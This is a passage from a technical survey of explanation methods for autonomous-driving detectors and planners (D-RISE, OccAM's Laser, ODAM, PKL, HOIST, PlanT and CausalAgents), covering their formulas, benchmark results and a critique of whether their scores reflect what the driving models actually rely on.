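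D-RISE also passed a version of the randomisation test, because its maps became unintelligible when the researchers randomised the detector's weights. On everyday photographs, its deletion score was barely better than that of plain gradients (0.0440 against 0.0464), but its insertion score was clearly better (0.5622 against 0.4561). Both tests measured the output with the similarity formula that D-RISE uses to build its maps, whereas the gradients explained only the class probability, so the comparison favours D-RISE. The black patches may also affect the detector directly, as they did with image classifiers.

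The brightest point of the map lay inside the object's box in 97% of cases. This test, called the pointing game, measures whether a map looks plausible, but YOLOv3 did not always rely on the object alone. For example, the average map for sinks was bright above the box, where the tap usually is.

### Removing points from a lidar scan

Each point in a lidar scan has a position and a reflectance, and software can delete points without replacing them. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) used this to extend the approach to 3D detectors. The method divides space into cubes (voxels) with 20 cm edges and keeps or deletes all the points in a cube together. Neighbouring points often go missing together in real scans too, when one object partly hides another. Each run randomly shifts and rotates the grid, so the results still distinguish between nearby points.

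The share of cubes to delete depends on distance, because laser beams spread out. A car 10 m away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 m away. If the software deleted the same share everywhere, the detector might find the near car every time and the far car never, and neither result would reveal which points mattered. Schinagl and colleagues therefore keep a cube at distance $r$ with probability

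$$P(r) = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)}$$

where $\rho(r)$ is the typical density of occupied cubes at that distance and $\lambda$ is a constant, chosen so that 15% of the cubes survive at 25 m. As in RISE, a point's score is the average similarity over the runs that kept it.

OccAM's Laser uses a stricter similarity formula than D-RISE. A candidate must have the same class as the original detection and overlap it, or it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is its confidence multiplied by separate factors for position, size and orientation. For example, suppose a candidate has a confidence of 0.8, its centre is 0.2 m off (a factor of 0.8), its size matches with an IoU of 0.9 (a factor of 0.9), and its heading is off by 0.1 radians (a factor of 0.9). Its score is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.52$. Using one factor at a time produces a map for that property. The roof, for example, mattered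 most for a car's orientation.

Most of the experiments used KITTI, a public dataset of German street scenes, and PointPillars, a detector that groups points into vertical columns. The head and shoulders mattered most for detecting pedestrians, while the most important parts of cars were the roof rails, the pillars between the windows, and the licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly. The maps also suggested why PointPillars made some mistakes. It had reported a trailer as a car, apparently because of the trailer's licence plate, and had done the same with a rubbish container, apparently because its top edge resembled a roof rail.

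SECOND, a voxel-based detector, relied less on the licence plates than PointPillars did and more on the pillars beside the windscreen, which are too thin for PointPillars' coarse columns. When Schinagl and colleagues retrained PointPillars without reflectance values, it relied more on the edges of the car. A car with a dirty or missing plate might therefore be harder for some detectors to find than for others, though the study didn't test this.

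OccAM's Laser tests faithfulness by deleting points inside the detected boxes in order of importance. Detections worsened faster than under random deletion when the most important points were deleted first, and more slowly when the least important were deleted first. The paper presents these results as curves, without a summary number. In the pointing game, OccAM scored 0.90, or 0.97 with the boxes enlarged by 10% because KITTI's boxes leave out the side mirrors.

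The detector's confidence did not fall to zero even when the deletion test removed every point inside the boxes. For some detections with empty boxes, the maps highlighted distinctive gaps in the surrounding ground points. Deleting an object's points therefore may not remove all evidence of the object, because its outline may remain in the ground around it. A researcher who wants to know how a planner would behave without a parked car would also have to restore the road surface.

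### Gradients instead of thousands of runs

OccAM needs 3,000 runs of the detector per scan, which takes about 50 seconds with PointPillars. That is fast enough for studying a few failures but too slow for a whole fleet's recordings. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) uses gradients to explain one detection in a camera image in about 2 milliseconds. Zhao and Chan report that D-RISE takes about three minutes per image with the detector they used. For an image with 20 detections, ODAM would be roughly 4,500 times as fast as D-RISE.

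The heatmap for an output $Y$, such as the class score or the left edge of a box, is

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_k}\Big) \circ A_k\Big)$$

where $A_k$ is the $k$-th feature map at a chosen layer, $\Phi$ smooths the gradients, $\circ$ multiplies point by point and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM averages the gradients for each feature map into a single number, which discards their location. In a group of people, it highlights everyone when asked about one person. ODAM keeps a separate gradient for every location, and so it can single out one of them.

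Zhao and Chan compared the methods on everyday photographs and on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes. The last row of the table is for a detector they trained to give different objects clearly separate heatmaps.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game, everyday scenes | Pointing game, crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7% | 15.7% |
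| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ODAM, separation training | 74.45 | 46.66 | 93.3% | 97.3% |

The deletion scores of ODAM and D-RISE are nearly the same. This time the choice of measure favoured ODAM, because the test measured the drop in the detector's confidence, which is the output that ODAM explained. But D-RISE's performance drops sharply in crowds. Zhao and Chan attribute this to the dataset's single category. When every candidate is a person, class probabilities do little to distinguish one person from another. That probably isn't the whole reason, since the overlap between boxes still distinguishes people, and masks of 16 by 16 cells may be too coarse for a crowd. Either way, D-RISE looks like a poor choice for a busy crossing.

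Separation training made the maps tidier but slightly worsened the deletion and insertion scores. Zhao and Chan suspect a real trade-off, because a map confined to one object has to leave out any context that the detector uses. ODAM also requires access to the network's internals and gradients that can flow through it. Some lidar detectors have a preprocessing step that stops gradients from reaching the points. *FFAM* (2024) instead works from a lidar detector's internal 3D feature maps. It breaks them into recurring patterns, then uses gradients to pick out what matters for one object.

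### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods replace random masks with a search. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) looks for a small set of image regions that is enough for the model to detect the object. It was designed for models such as Grounding DINO, which find objects from a text description. Its greedy search tries every region, keeps the best one, and repeats with the rest, so ranking 100 regions takes 5,050 model runs. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discards unpromising regions early and reports over 95% of the greedy search's faithfulness with 20% of the computation.

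*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tested the faithfulness of D-RISE and EigenCAM, which uses a network's activations, on pedestrians in different driving domains. Deletion scores correlated strongly with the strength of the original detection (0.70 to 0.82), so a comparison between two detectors may partly reflect which one is more confident. Faithfulness still differed between domains after controlling for detection strength, so a good score on recordings from one city is weak evidence about faithfulness on recordings from another.

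Some newer detectors merge their sensor data into a bird's-eye view, a shared map of the scene from above, which *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as a mainstream approach. An engineer may then want to know which sensor a detection came from as well as which pixels. Some networks contain weights that appear to show this. *MIC-BEV* (2025), a detector for roadside cameras, weights each camera separately for every cell of the map. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) interprets its network's fusion weights as reliance on lidar, which averaged 45.7% and was slightly higher for motorcycles and bicycles (47%) than for trucks and trailers (43%). Such weights show how the network mixes its inputs but, like the attention weights in Kim and Canny's steering network, they don't show how much the output would change without one of those inputs, such as lidar.

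In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which sensors had detected each of about 400,000 objects in three driving datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 m, a range that designers usually leave to lidar. The researchers analysed these patterns with Shapley values computed separately for each distance zone. The results describe where each sensor tends to succeed but can't explain why a fused detector reported a particular cone.

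### From the detection to the plan

Even a perfectly faithful map of why a detector reported a pedestrian doesn't show whether the planner used the detection. The planner might have braked for something else or ignored the pedestrian. A map for one frame also doesn't show whether the object will be classified differently in the next, as happened repeatedly before the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, connect the two stages by scoring a detector's errors according to how much they change a plan. They trained a planner on nuScenes to predict where a car will be over roughly the next four seconds, given a map and the boxes of the objects around it. They then run it once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes. Their metric, planning KL-divergence or PKL, is

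$$\mathrm{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0 < \Delta \le T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*_{\le t}) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s_{\le t}))\big)$$

where $A$ is the detector, $s$ the sensor data, $o^*$ the true boxes and $p_\theta$ the planner's probabilities for the ego vehicle's position $x$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum p \log (p/q)$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are identical.

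Suppose there are only two positions, stopped or past the crossing. With a pedestrian in the lane, the planner gives "stopped" a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.1, and the divergence is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} = 1.76$. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement might lower the probability of stopping from 0.10 to 0.08, a divergence of about 0.003. A conventional accuracy score would count the two errors equally.

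Removing one true box at a time and computing PKL gives an importance score for each object. Because this leave-one-out method never removes two objects together, two pedestrians crossing side by side may both get low scores. The objects with high scores were not always the closest to the car. Philion and colleagues also asked crowdworkers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, in 75 scenes where PKL disagreed with the standard nuScenes score. The workers sided with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, although some workers' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task. Their agreement makes the ranking plausible, but it isn't evidence about what any real planner relies on.

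The planner in PKL is a separate network that Philion and colleagues trained for the metric, and they don't claim it is perfect. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that different planners can give the same detections different scores, and that only scores from the same planner are comparable. To find out whether a particular vehicle used a detection, an engineer has to alter the objects that that vehicle's own planner receives.

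## Objects that people judge important: HOIST and the labelled datasets

Philion and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous. Other researchers have asked people to judge the importance of individual objects, then trained models to predict those judgments or tested how well models do so. They call this task object importance estimation. It is clearly useful for driver assistance, where a system should warn the driver about a jaywalking pedestrian but not about every parked car. Some of the researchers also present it as a way to make automated driving explainable, but that use is much harder to justify.

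The usual measure of success is average precision. A method ranks the objects by score, and for each object that people labelled important, the researcher calculates what fraction of the objects down to that rank are important. Average precision is the mean of those fractions, and it is 1 when all the important objects rank above all the others. Suppose people labelled a truck and a cyclist important, and a method ranks the truck first, a parked car second and the cyclist third. The fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83.

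### What the researchers asked

In *Are All Objects Equal?*, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2017) showed KITTI videos to 18 people on a large screen in a driving simulator. The subjects imagined driving in each situation and rated the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in every tenth frame from 1 (high) to 3 (low), according to how much attention they would have given each one. The median rating was high for 267 of 562 cyclist labels but only 293 of 15,057 vehicle labels, partly because KITTI contains so many parked cars.

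In *Goal-oriented Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*, Gao, Tawari and Martin (2019) asked more narrowly which road users were relevant to the driver's control decision. By this definition, no road user matters while the car waits at a red light, because none of them would change what the driver does. They removed the frames in which a signal had this effect. In the crossing example, their annotators would presumably have credited only the light, not the pedestrian.

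In *Rank2Tell* (Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues), annotators marked the objects that the ego vehicle should attend to for safe driving, ranked them by importance as high, medium or low, and wrote down why. They saw the car's speed and intended turn, but only the previous four seconds of video, so they could not judge with hindsight. A typical reason was that a pedestrian was crossing towards the car from the right while the car was about to turn right. These reasons explain the annotators' judgement and did not involve a driving model.

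Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) asked the broadest question in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*: what would people watch out for if they took control of the car at the end of a clip? This includes a car that is doing nothing remarkable now but could soon cause trouble. By contrast, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On-Road Object Importance Estimation* that a driver may regard an oncoming car as unimportant if a lane marking separates the two vehicles. The same car could therefore count as important in one dataset and unimportant in another.

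| Dataset | Material | Labellers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohn-Bar and Trivedi | 8 KITTI videos, about 17,000 object labels | 18 people | Good on low importance, weaker on the rest |
| Gao and colleagues | 743 videos of Californian intersections, 4,268 important objects | Experienced drivers | No figure |
| Rank2Tell (Sachdeva and colleagues) | 116 intersection clips of about 20 seconds | 43 people, five per clip | Intra-class correlation of 0.92 |
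| HOIST (Gupta and colleagues) | 409 simulated clips of 13 seconds, 642 important objects | 188 people with US driving licences, at least five per clip | No figure |
| TOI (Nan and colleagues) | 9,858 KITTI frames, 44,120 object labels, 5,052 of them "important" | One driver, with a second checking | No figure, disputes settled by discussion |

### How far people agree

People agree best about what to ignore. The Rank2Tell figures show this clearly when grouped by the rating that most annotators gave an object:

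| Most common rating | All five agreed | At least three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Not important | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| Low | 0.7% | 61.7% |
| Medium | 6.0% | 66.2% |
| High | 28.4% | 88.2% |

Sachdeva and colleagues describe the intra-class correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, as excellent. But the figure covers the whole dataset, including the many objects that nearly everyone ignored, so it is a poor guide to agreement on the rest. In one scene, the car was about to turn right and two pedestrians were on the crossing to its right. Four of the five annotators marked one pedestrian as important, but only one annotator marked the other.

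The final Rank2Tell labels exclude votes for "not important" whenever some annotators marked the object, to avoid underestimating a danger. This precaution is sensible, but it makes agreement look better. When Sachdeva and colleagues applied the rule in a second analysis, annotators agreed completely on 66.6% of low-importance objects, compared with 0.7% when every vote counted.

The ratings also depend on who gives them. Among Ohn-Bar and Trivedi's subjects, years of driving experience correlated at 0.78 with the share of objects rated high and at -0.82 with the share rated low. Age gave almost the same correlations, and 18 people are too few to separate the effects of age and experience. Sachdeva and colleagues also found a strong correlation with experience. However, they explain one disagreement by suggesting that experienced drivers reserve the high rating for objects close to the car,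 which seems to imply that experienced drivers would rate fewer objects high.

The other datasets deal with disagreement between annotators before it can be measured. In HOIST, an object counts as important if at least three annotators marked it and as unimportant if at most one did. Objects with exactly two votes are left out of the test. This protects the results from careless annotators, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. For TOI, a second driver checked the first driver's labels, and a third joined the discussion if they could not agree. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving situations, gives annotators guidelines that prioritize traffic controls, nearby objects, moving objects and anything likely to affect the space the car will drive into. Such guidelines probably make labels more consistent, partly by specifying in advance what counts as important.

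### Predicting the labels

Gao and colleagues gave their model the car's planned route as well as the video. They described the route by its curvature over roughly the next 10 metres, in the same form as PilotNet's steering command. They worked from recordings, so they reconstructed each planned route from the turns the car went on to make.

Adding route information raised average precision only from 0.690 to 0.708 overall, because most frames showed the car going straight. The gain was much larger for left turns (0.427 to 0.517) and right turns (0.488 to 0.583). That makes sense because people on the right-hand crossing matter to a driver turning right but hardly at all to one turning left.

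*Interaction Graphs for Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos* (Zhang, Tawari and colleagues, 2020) uses the same recordings, but its network treats each object as a node in a graph and learns how strongly each one should influence the scores of the others. In the paper's main example, pedestrians are crossing beyond the car in front. That car would stop the ego vehicle from reaching them, so the annotator labelled only the car. The network reached 0.714 without being given the route, and 0.683 when the researchers removed the graph. Some of its remaining errors came from the labels. One annotator had marked parked cars that nobody was about to drive, and one label covered a piece of road.

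The car in front and the pedestrians are redundant causes, like the light and the pedestrian at the crossing, but the annotator credited only the nearer one. There is no reason to expect a planner's behaviour to follow that convention.

A model that does well on one set of labels may not do well on another. On TOI, Nan and colleagues report an average precision of 0.60 for their own model, 0.50 for Gao and colleagues' and 0.16 for Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' model classified every object as unimportant and was still right 91% of the time, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. The lower scores may reflect the different labels, but differences in the amount of data or in training could also explain them.

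### How HOIST changes the motion of a vehicle

HOIST stands for "Human-annotated Object Importance in Simulated Traffic". Gupta and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, had a rule-based driver follow six routes in CARLA and cut the recordings into clips. They limited the number of clips on straight roads, where the important objects are usually just the cars directly ahead and behind. Annotators watched each clip from above and drew boxes around the important vehicles and pedestrians in the last frame. This view gives more context than the view through a windscreen, but it may also show vehicles that the driver could not have seen.

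The algorithm that Gupta and colleagues tested on these clips does not learn from the labels. It uses LAV, a driving agent that predicts trajectories for the ego vehicle and the vehicles around it from lidar scans. The algorithm computes two scores for each vehicle.

The first is the removal score. The software deletes the lidar points inside the box of vehicle $i$, runs LAV again and compares the two planned trajectories:

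$$\mathrm{RS}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert w_{\mathrm{ego},k} - \hat{w}^{\,i}_{\mathrm{ego},k} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $w_{\mathrm{ego},k}$ is the ego vehicle's $k$-th waypoint in the original scene, $\hat{w}^{\,i}_{\mathrm{ego},k}$ is the same waypoint without vehicle $i$, and $K$ is 20. In the researchers' example, a blue car is important because the ego vehicle would speed up without it. Suppose LAV plans only three waypoints, which lie 1, 2 and 3 metres ahead with the blue car present and 2, 4 and 6 metres ahead without it. The removal score is then $1 + 4 + 9 = 14$.

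The second example is a red car that would risk a collision if it changed lanes. Deleting it may not alter the plan at all, because for now it is keeping to its own lane. The algorithm therefore takes the red car's predicted trajectory and edits it. In one version the car stops dead, in another it speeds up, and in others it cuts into an adjacent lane at 45 degrees. The algorithm edits the ego vehicle's trajectory in the same ways, in case the ego vehicle has to make an emergency manoeuvre. It then finds the waypoint $k_i^*$ at which the two vehicles come closest and computes the velocity perturbation score:

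$$\mathrm{VS}_i = \begin{cases} -k_i^* & \text{if they come closer than a safety threshold} \\ -K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the red car's lane change would bring it too close at waypoint 4, its velocity score is -4, whereas a car that never comes too close scores -20. The algorithm rescales the velocity and removal scores to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset and keeps the larger of the two. If the velocity scores range from -20 to 0, the red car gets 0.8, even if its removal score is zero.

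For the velocity score, the algorithm only checks whether the edited paths would collide. It does not run LAV again on a scan in which the red car is swerving. Gupta and colleagues write that they score a vehicle by how a change to its motion affects the ego vehicle's driving, but strictly speaking that is true only of removal. The algorithm scores pedestrians without a counterfactual, giving higher scores to those closer to the ego vehicle.

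### Results and ablations

Gupta and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler ones: treating all objects as equally important, ranking them by closeness to the ego vehicle, and using the attention weights of PlanT, a planner that receives a list of objects. They also tested each of their two scores alone. They evaluated each method by F1, which balances false alarms against misses, using the threshold that gave that method its best F1.

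| Method | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All objects equal | 0.159 | 0.277 |
| Removal score only | 0.466 | 0.444 |
| PlanT's attention weights | 0.572 | 0.594 |
| Velocity perturbations only | 0.621 | 0.670 |
| Closeness to the ego vehicle | 0.630 | 0.599 |
| Full method | 0.710 | 0.708 |

The lane change contributed the most of the three edits. Average precision fell to 0.565 without it, to 0.652 without the hard stop and to 0.701 without the speed-up. Leaving the ego vehicle's own trajectory unedited reduced average precision to 0.635. The largest drop, to 0.435, came from treating all predicted collisions as equally important regardless of how soon they would happen, which suggests that people give a lot of weight to timing when they judge importance.

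For pedestrians alone, closeness scored 0.996. The method designed for vehicles scored 0.963 because it missed pedestrians on the pavement whom the annotators had marked. The 0.996 deserves some caution because Gupta and colleagues chose closeness for its performance on HOIST, the same dataset they report the result on, and because HOIST contains only 45 important pedestrians.

The removal score is the most relevant row of the table for explaining a driving model, because it is the only part of the method that measures the model's reliance on an object. It matched the annotators' judgments much less well than distance did, even though measuring distance doesn't involve a driving agent. Most of the full method's agreement with people comes from checking for collisions between edited paths.

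### Does agreement make it an explanation?

The annotators never saw LAV drive, and their labels would be the same however well or badly it planned. If an agent ignored vehicles joining from the left, people would still label such a vehicle important. A faithful method would give the vehicle a score of zero, which would lower the method's result on HOIST even though it described the agent correctly. Ranking objects by distance would do better on HOIST but would not show that the agent ignores these vehicles.

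The velocity score has much the same problem. The red car gets the same score for two agents that plan the same path and predict the same path for the red car, even if one would brake for a swerving car and the other would drive into it. An engineer could distinguish the agents by altering the lidar scan so that the red car has begun to swerve, then running each agent on it. That would be a true counterfactual test of how each agent responds to motion, and it seems a natural next step from HOIST.

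Gupta and colleagues suggest that disagreements between their method and people can help locate scenes where a driving agent behaves unexpectedly, though they do not claim that their scores are faithful to LAV. In one such scene, deleting a black truck made LAV plan to slow down. They call the resulting removal score incorrect, but it was wrong only as a prediction of what people would say. It correctly measured a change in LAV's plan, and an engineer would want to know why the plan changed.

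This is a reasonable use of human labels, though a mismatch is only a reason to look more closely. Deleting the truck's points leaves a gap in the scan, and the experiments with OccAM's Laser suggest that some lidar networks respond to such gaps. LAV may have slowed down because of the gap rather than because the truck was missing. Other mismatches will arise because two objects were redundant, or because people marked a car for what it might do later. The paper gives examples but does not count how many mismatches revealed a fault in LAV. Mismatches in the velocity score are even less informative. The method wrongly flagged a white car in a distant lane because it had edited both vehicles' paths so that they met, which reveals little about LAV. Searching for mismatches will also miss scenes where the agent responds to the right object for the wrong reason.

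Two papers from 2026 instead try to measure what the driving model relies on. *Attention Is Not Relevance* defines an object's relevance as its impact on the autonomous vehicle's own driving. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* scores each object by its effect on the planned trajectory, without human labels. Such a score does not show whether the planner is relying on the right objects. To check that, an engineer still needs an outside standard, such as human judgement.

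Human labels are also the right target for some other jobs, such as warning drivers, where a system should probably flag what an attentive driver would want to know about. Labels can improve a detector too. When Ohn-Bar and Trivedi penalised mistakes on important objects more heavily in training, a small detector's average precision rose by 6.1 percentage points on high-importance vehicles and by less than 2 points on KITTI's standard difficulty levels. A larger detector gained 3.4 points on high-importance vehicles and lost slightly on the standard levels.

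*FocusDrive* (2026) trains a driving model on examples that give an object chosen by a person, followed by the driving plan. The model may learn to name the object a person would have chosen without basing its plan on that object. Researchers can check what a model relies on by deleting the objects that people consider irrelevant and seeing whether its output changes, as they have done with the CausalAgents labels.

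## Planners that receive a list of objects: PlanT and CausalAgents

Deleting a road user is simplest when the model receives road users as a list, because removing one leaves no hole in an image to fill and no gap in a lidar scan for the network to react to. PlanT, a planner from the University of Tübingen, takes such a list. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) trained it to drive in the CARLA simulator and proposed estimating each vehicle's importance from the network's attention weights, without deleting anything.

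PlanT represents every vehicle within 30 metres as a box described by six numbers: speed, two coordinates, orientation, width and length. Two more boxes mark the route ahead. The network converts each box into a token, a long vector of numbers, and adds one extra token that stands for no object. PlanT is a transformer, a network whose tokens exchange information layer by layer, and the extra token collects information from the others. A decoder then turns this summary token into four waypoints.

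PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based expert with access to the other vehicles' upcoming actions. On Longest6, a CARLA benchmark, PlanT's driving score was 81.36 and the expert's was 76.91. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. PlanT's result had a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three evaluations, so the two performed about equally well.

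PlanT's attention weights could not rank the red light or the pedestrian at the crossing. The 2022 version does not take pedestrians as input, and the light enters the decoder as a yes-or-no flag that bypasses the attention layers.

### Letting the expert see one vehicle

In an attention layer, each token takes a weighted average of the information in all the tokens:

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

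Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. The weights sum to 1. Each layer has several units, called heads, that compute such averages in parallel. Renz and colleagues score a vehicle by adding up the weights that the summary token gives it over all layers and heads.

The PlanT paper tests the model's vehicle scores with the expert, which brakes for one vehicle at a time. At each step, PlanT runs without its plan being carried out, and the expert drives while seeing only the vehicle PlanT scored highest. The result is the expert's driving score as a percentage of its normal score. The paper compares this with using the nearest vehicle and with using a leave-one-out ranking from PlanCNN, a convolutional planner that receives the same information as an image drawn from above.

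| How the test chose the one visible vehicle | Expert's relative driving score |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the ego vehicle | 29.13 |
| Largest effect on PlanCNN's waypoints when removed | 82.83 |
| Most attention in PlanT | 96.82 |

The expert drove almost normally when given the vehicle PlanT chose, so PlanT usually picked the vehicle the expert needed to see. In one scene, two cars close ahead were pulling away fast, and PlanT gave the most attention to a car beyond them that the ego vehicle would have hit without braking. PlanT also made mistakes, such as picking an irrelevant car just behind the ego vehicle.

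But the test doesn't use PlanT's own plan. The expert drives, so the result would be the same if PlanT's decoder ignored the vehicle with the most attention. The test shows that attention can find the vehicle a competent driver should react to, but not that PlanT relies on that vehicle. It also doesn't show that attention works better than removal, because the two rankings came from different networks. Ranking vehicles by removing each one from PlanT's input would have settled that. The results also depend on what the rankings are judged against. Closeness to the ego vehicle comes last here, but it did slightly better than PlanT's attention on the human labels in HOIST.

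### When attention and deletion disagree

A little algebra shows why a large weight can mean little. If token $j$ disappears from a single attention layer, the other weights grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again, and the output changes by

$$o - o_{\setminus j} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j}\,(v_j - o)$$

The effect of deleting a token depends on its attention weight and on how far its information differs from the average. Suppose each token supplies one number, a reduction in speed. A car ahead has a weight of 0.6 and supplies 4 m/s, a parked van has 0.3 and supplies 2 m/s, and a cyclist has 0.1 and supplies 10 m/s. The weighted average is 4 m/s. Deleting the car leaves the average at 4 m/s, although the car has most of the attention. Deleting the cyclist lowers it to 3.3 m/s, and deleting the van raises it to 4.9 m/s.

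Attention weights are even harder to interpret in a full transformer. After the first layer, the car's token already contains information about the cyclist, so a weight on the car may actually reflect the cyclist's influence.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* compares attention with deletion in PlanT 2.0, a successor whose list also includes pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and construction obstacles. The researchers deleted every object in turn in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and computed

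$$R_i = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_i}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_i}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

where $\Delta v_i$ is the change in planned speed and $\mathrm{ADE}_i$ is the average displacement of the planned path. An object counts as relevant if $R_i$ exceeds 1. The two thresholds reflect an oddity of the model: its plan changes when the same objects arrive in a different order. In 99% of cases, reordering changed the speed by no more than 2.0 m/s and the path by no more than 1.5 m, so any smaller effect of a deletion could be noise.

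The researchers then ranked the objects by attention and flagged those above the first sharp drop in the scores. The table gives the results for summing the attention weights, the method used in the original PlanT.

| Road | Relevant objects found, scenes with one | Relevant objects found, scenes with two | Flagged objects that were relevant, scenes with one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
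| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column uses a stricter definition of a sharp drop than the other two, so these figures do not all come from the same setting. Attention tended to be highest on the vehicle directly ahead. That works on a straight road, but at one intersection it picked out a car that was already leaving and missed another that was crossing the ego vehicle's path.

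Some of the false alarms may result from how the reference defines relevance. In a queue, the nearest car may count as irrelevant because the next car alone would lead to much the same plan. An object that changes the speed by 1.5 m/s also counts as irrelevant. The misses are harder to attribute to the reference, because deleting those objects did change the plan.

### Deleting the agents that should not matter

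In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict where road users will go. They deleted the road users that people consider irrelevant from the models' input. Their benchmark, CausalAgents, uses Waymo's public recordings, and each model predicts the path of the autonomous vehicle that made the recording.

Five people watched each 20-second segment and marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the autonomous vehicle. One vote was enough to make an agent "causal", because the researchers wanted to avoid deleting anything that mattered. Of the causal agents, 24% had only one vote. On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. The researchers deleted the rest by marking their data as invalid at every time step, then ran the forecasters again.

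Each forecaster proposes six trajectories, and its error, minADE, is the average distance between the recorded trajectory and the closest of the six. Roelofs and colleagues measured how much this error changed in each of $n$ scenes, regardless of direction:

$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| \mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}} - \mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{original}} \big|$$

If the error rises from 0.4 to 0.6 m in one scene and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 m in another, the average error stays at 0.4 m, but $\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta)$ is 0.2 m, or 50% of the original error. The direction of the change did vary in practice. For the forecaster MultiPath++, deleting the non-causal agents reduced the error in 43% of scenes.

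| Forecaster | Original error (m) | Error after deletion (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Abs(Δ) relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, trained on all agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, all agents, joint forecasts | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |
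| SceneTransformer, all agents, separate forecasts | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |

The average error rose by only 2% to 8%, so the main result, a change of 25% to 38%, is not a loss of accuracy. Most scenes barely changed, while a small number changed by more than a metre and some by as much as 8 metres. The relative figure also makes inaccurate models look better. For example, the version of MultiPath++ with the lowest percentage had the largest change in metres.

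The number of deleted agents explains much of the effect. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, the average change in error fell from 0.131 to 0.051 m. Deleting the causal agents changed the error by 0.145 m, so the models responded more strongly to the agents that people had marked. Deleting nearly every agent may produce scenes unlike the training data. The researchers also suspect that models memorise details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, and infer the shape of the road from other vehicles instead of from the map. In some scenes, the forecasts no longer followed the road layout once those vehicles were deleted.

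Changing the training data made the models slightly more robust. Randomly dropping stationary agents from MultiPath++'s training scenes lowered $\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta)$ from 0.226 to 0.183 m and also reduced the original error. Dropping agents whether or not they moved improved robustness less and made the forecasts less accurate. In a separate experiment, using the human labels to drop only non-causal agents lowered $\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta)$ from 0.150 to 0.138 m, but the relative change fell only from 38% to 37%. Larger training sets improved both accuracy and robustness.

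Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that people labelled the agents one by one, whereas the main test deletes all the "non-causal" agents together. Under the CausalAgents instructions, labellers looking at a queue of five cars needed to mark only the car directly in front of the autonomous vehicle, even if the first car's braking would eventually stop them all. Deleting the other cars removes the reason for the stop, so a forecaster that then predicts a faster journey may be right. In simulated crowds, Rahimi and colleagues found that removing more than two "non-causal" neighbours often changed a pedestrian's course.

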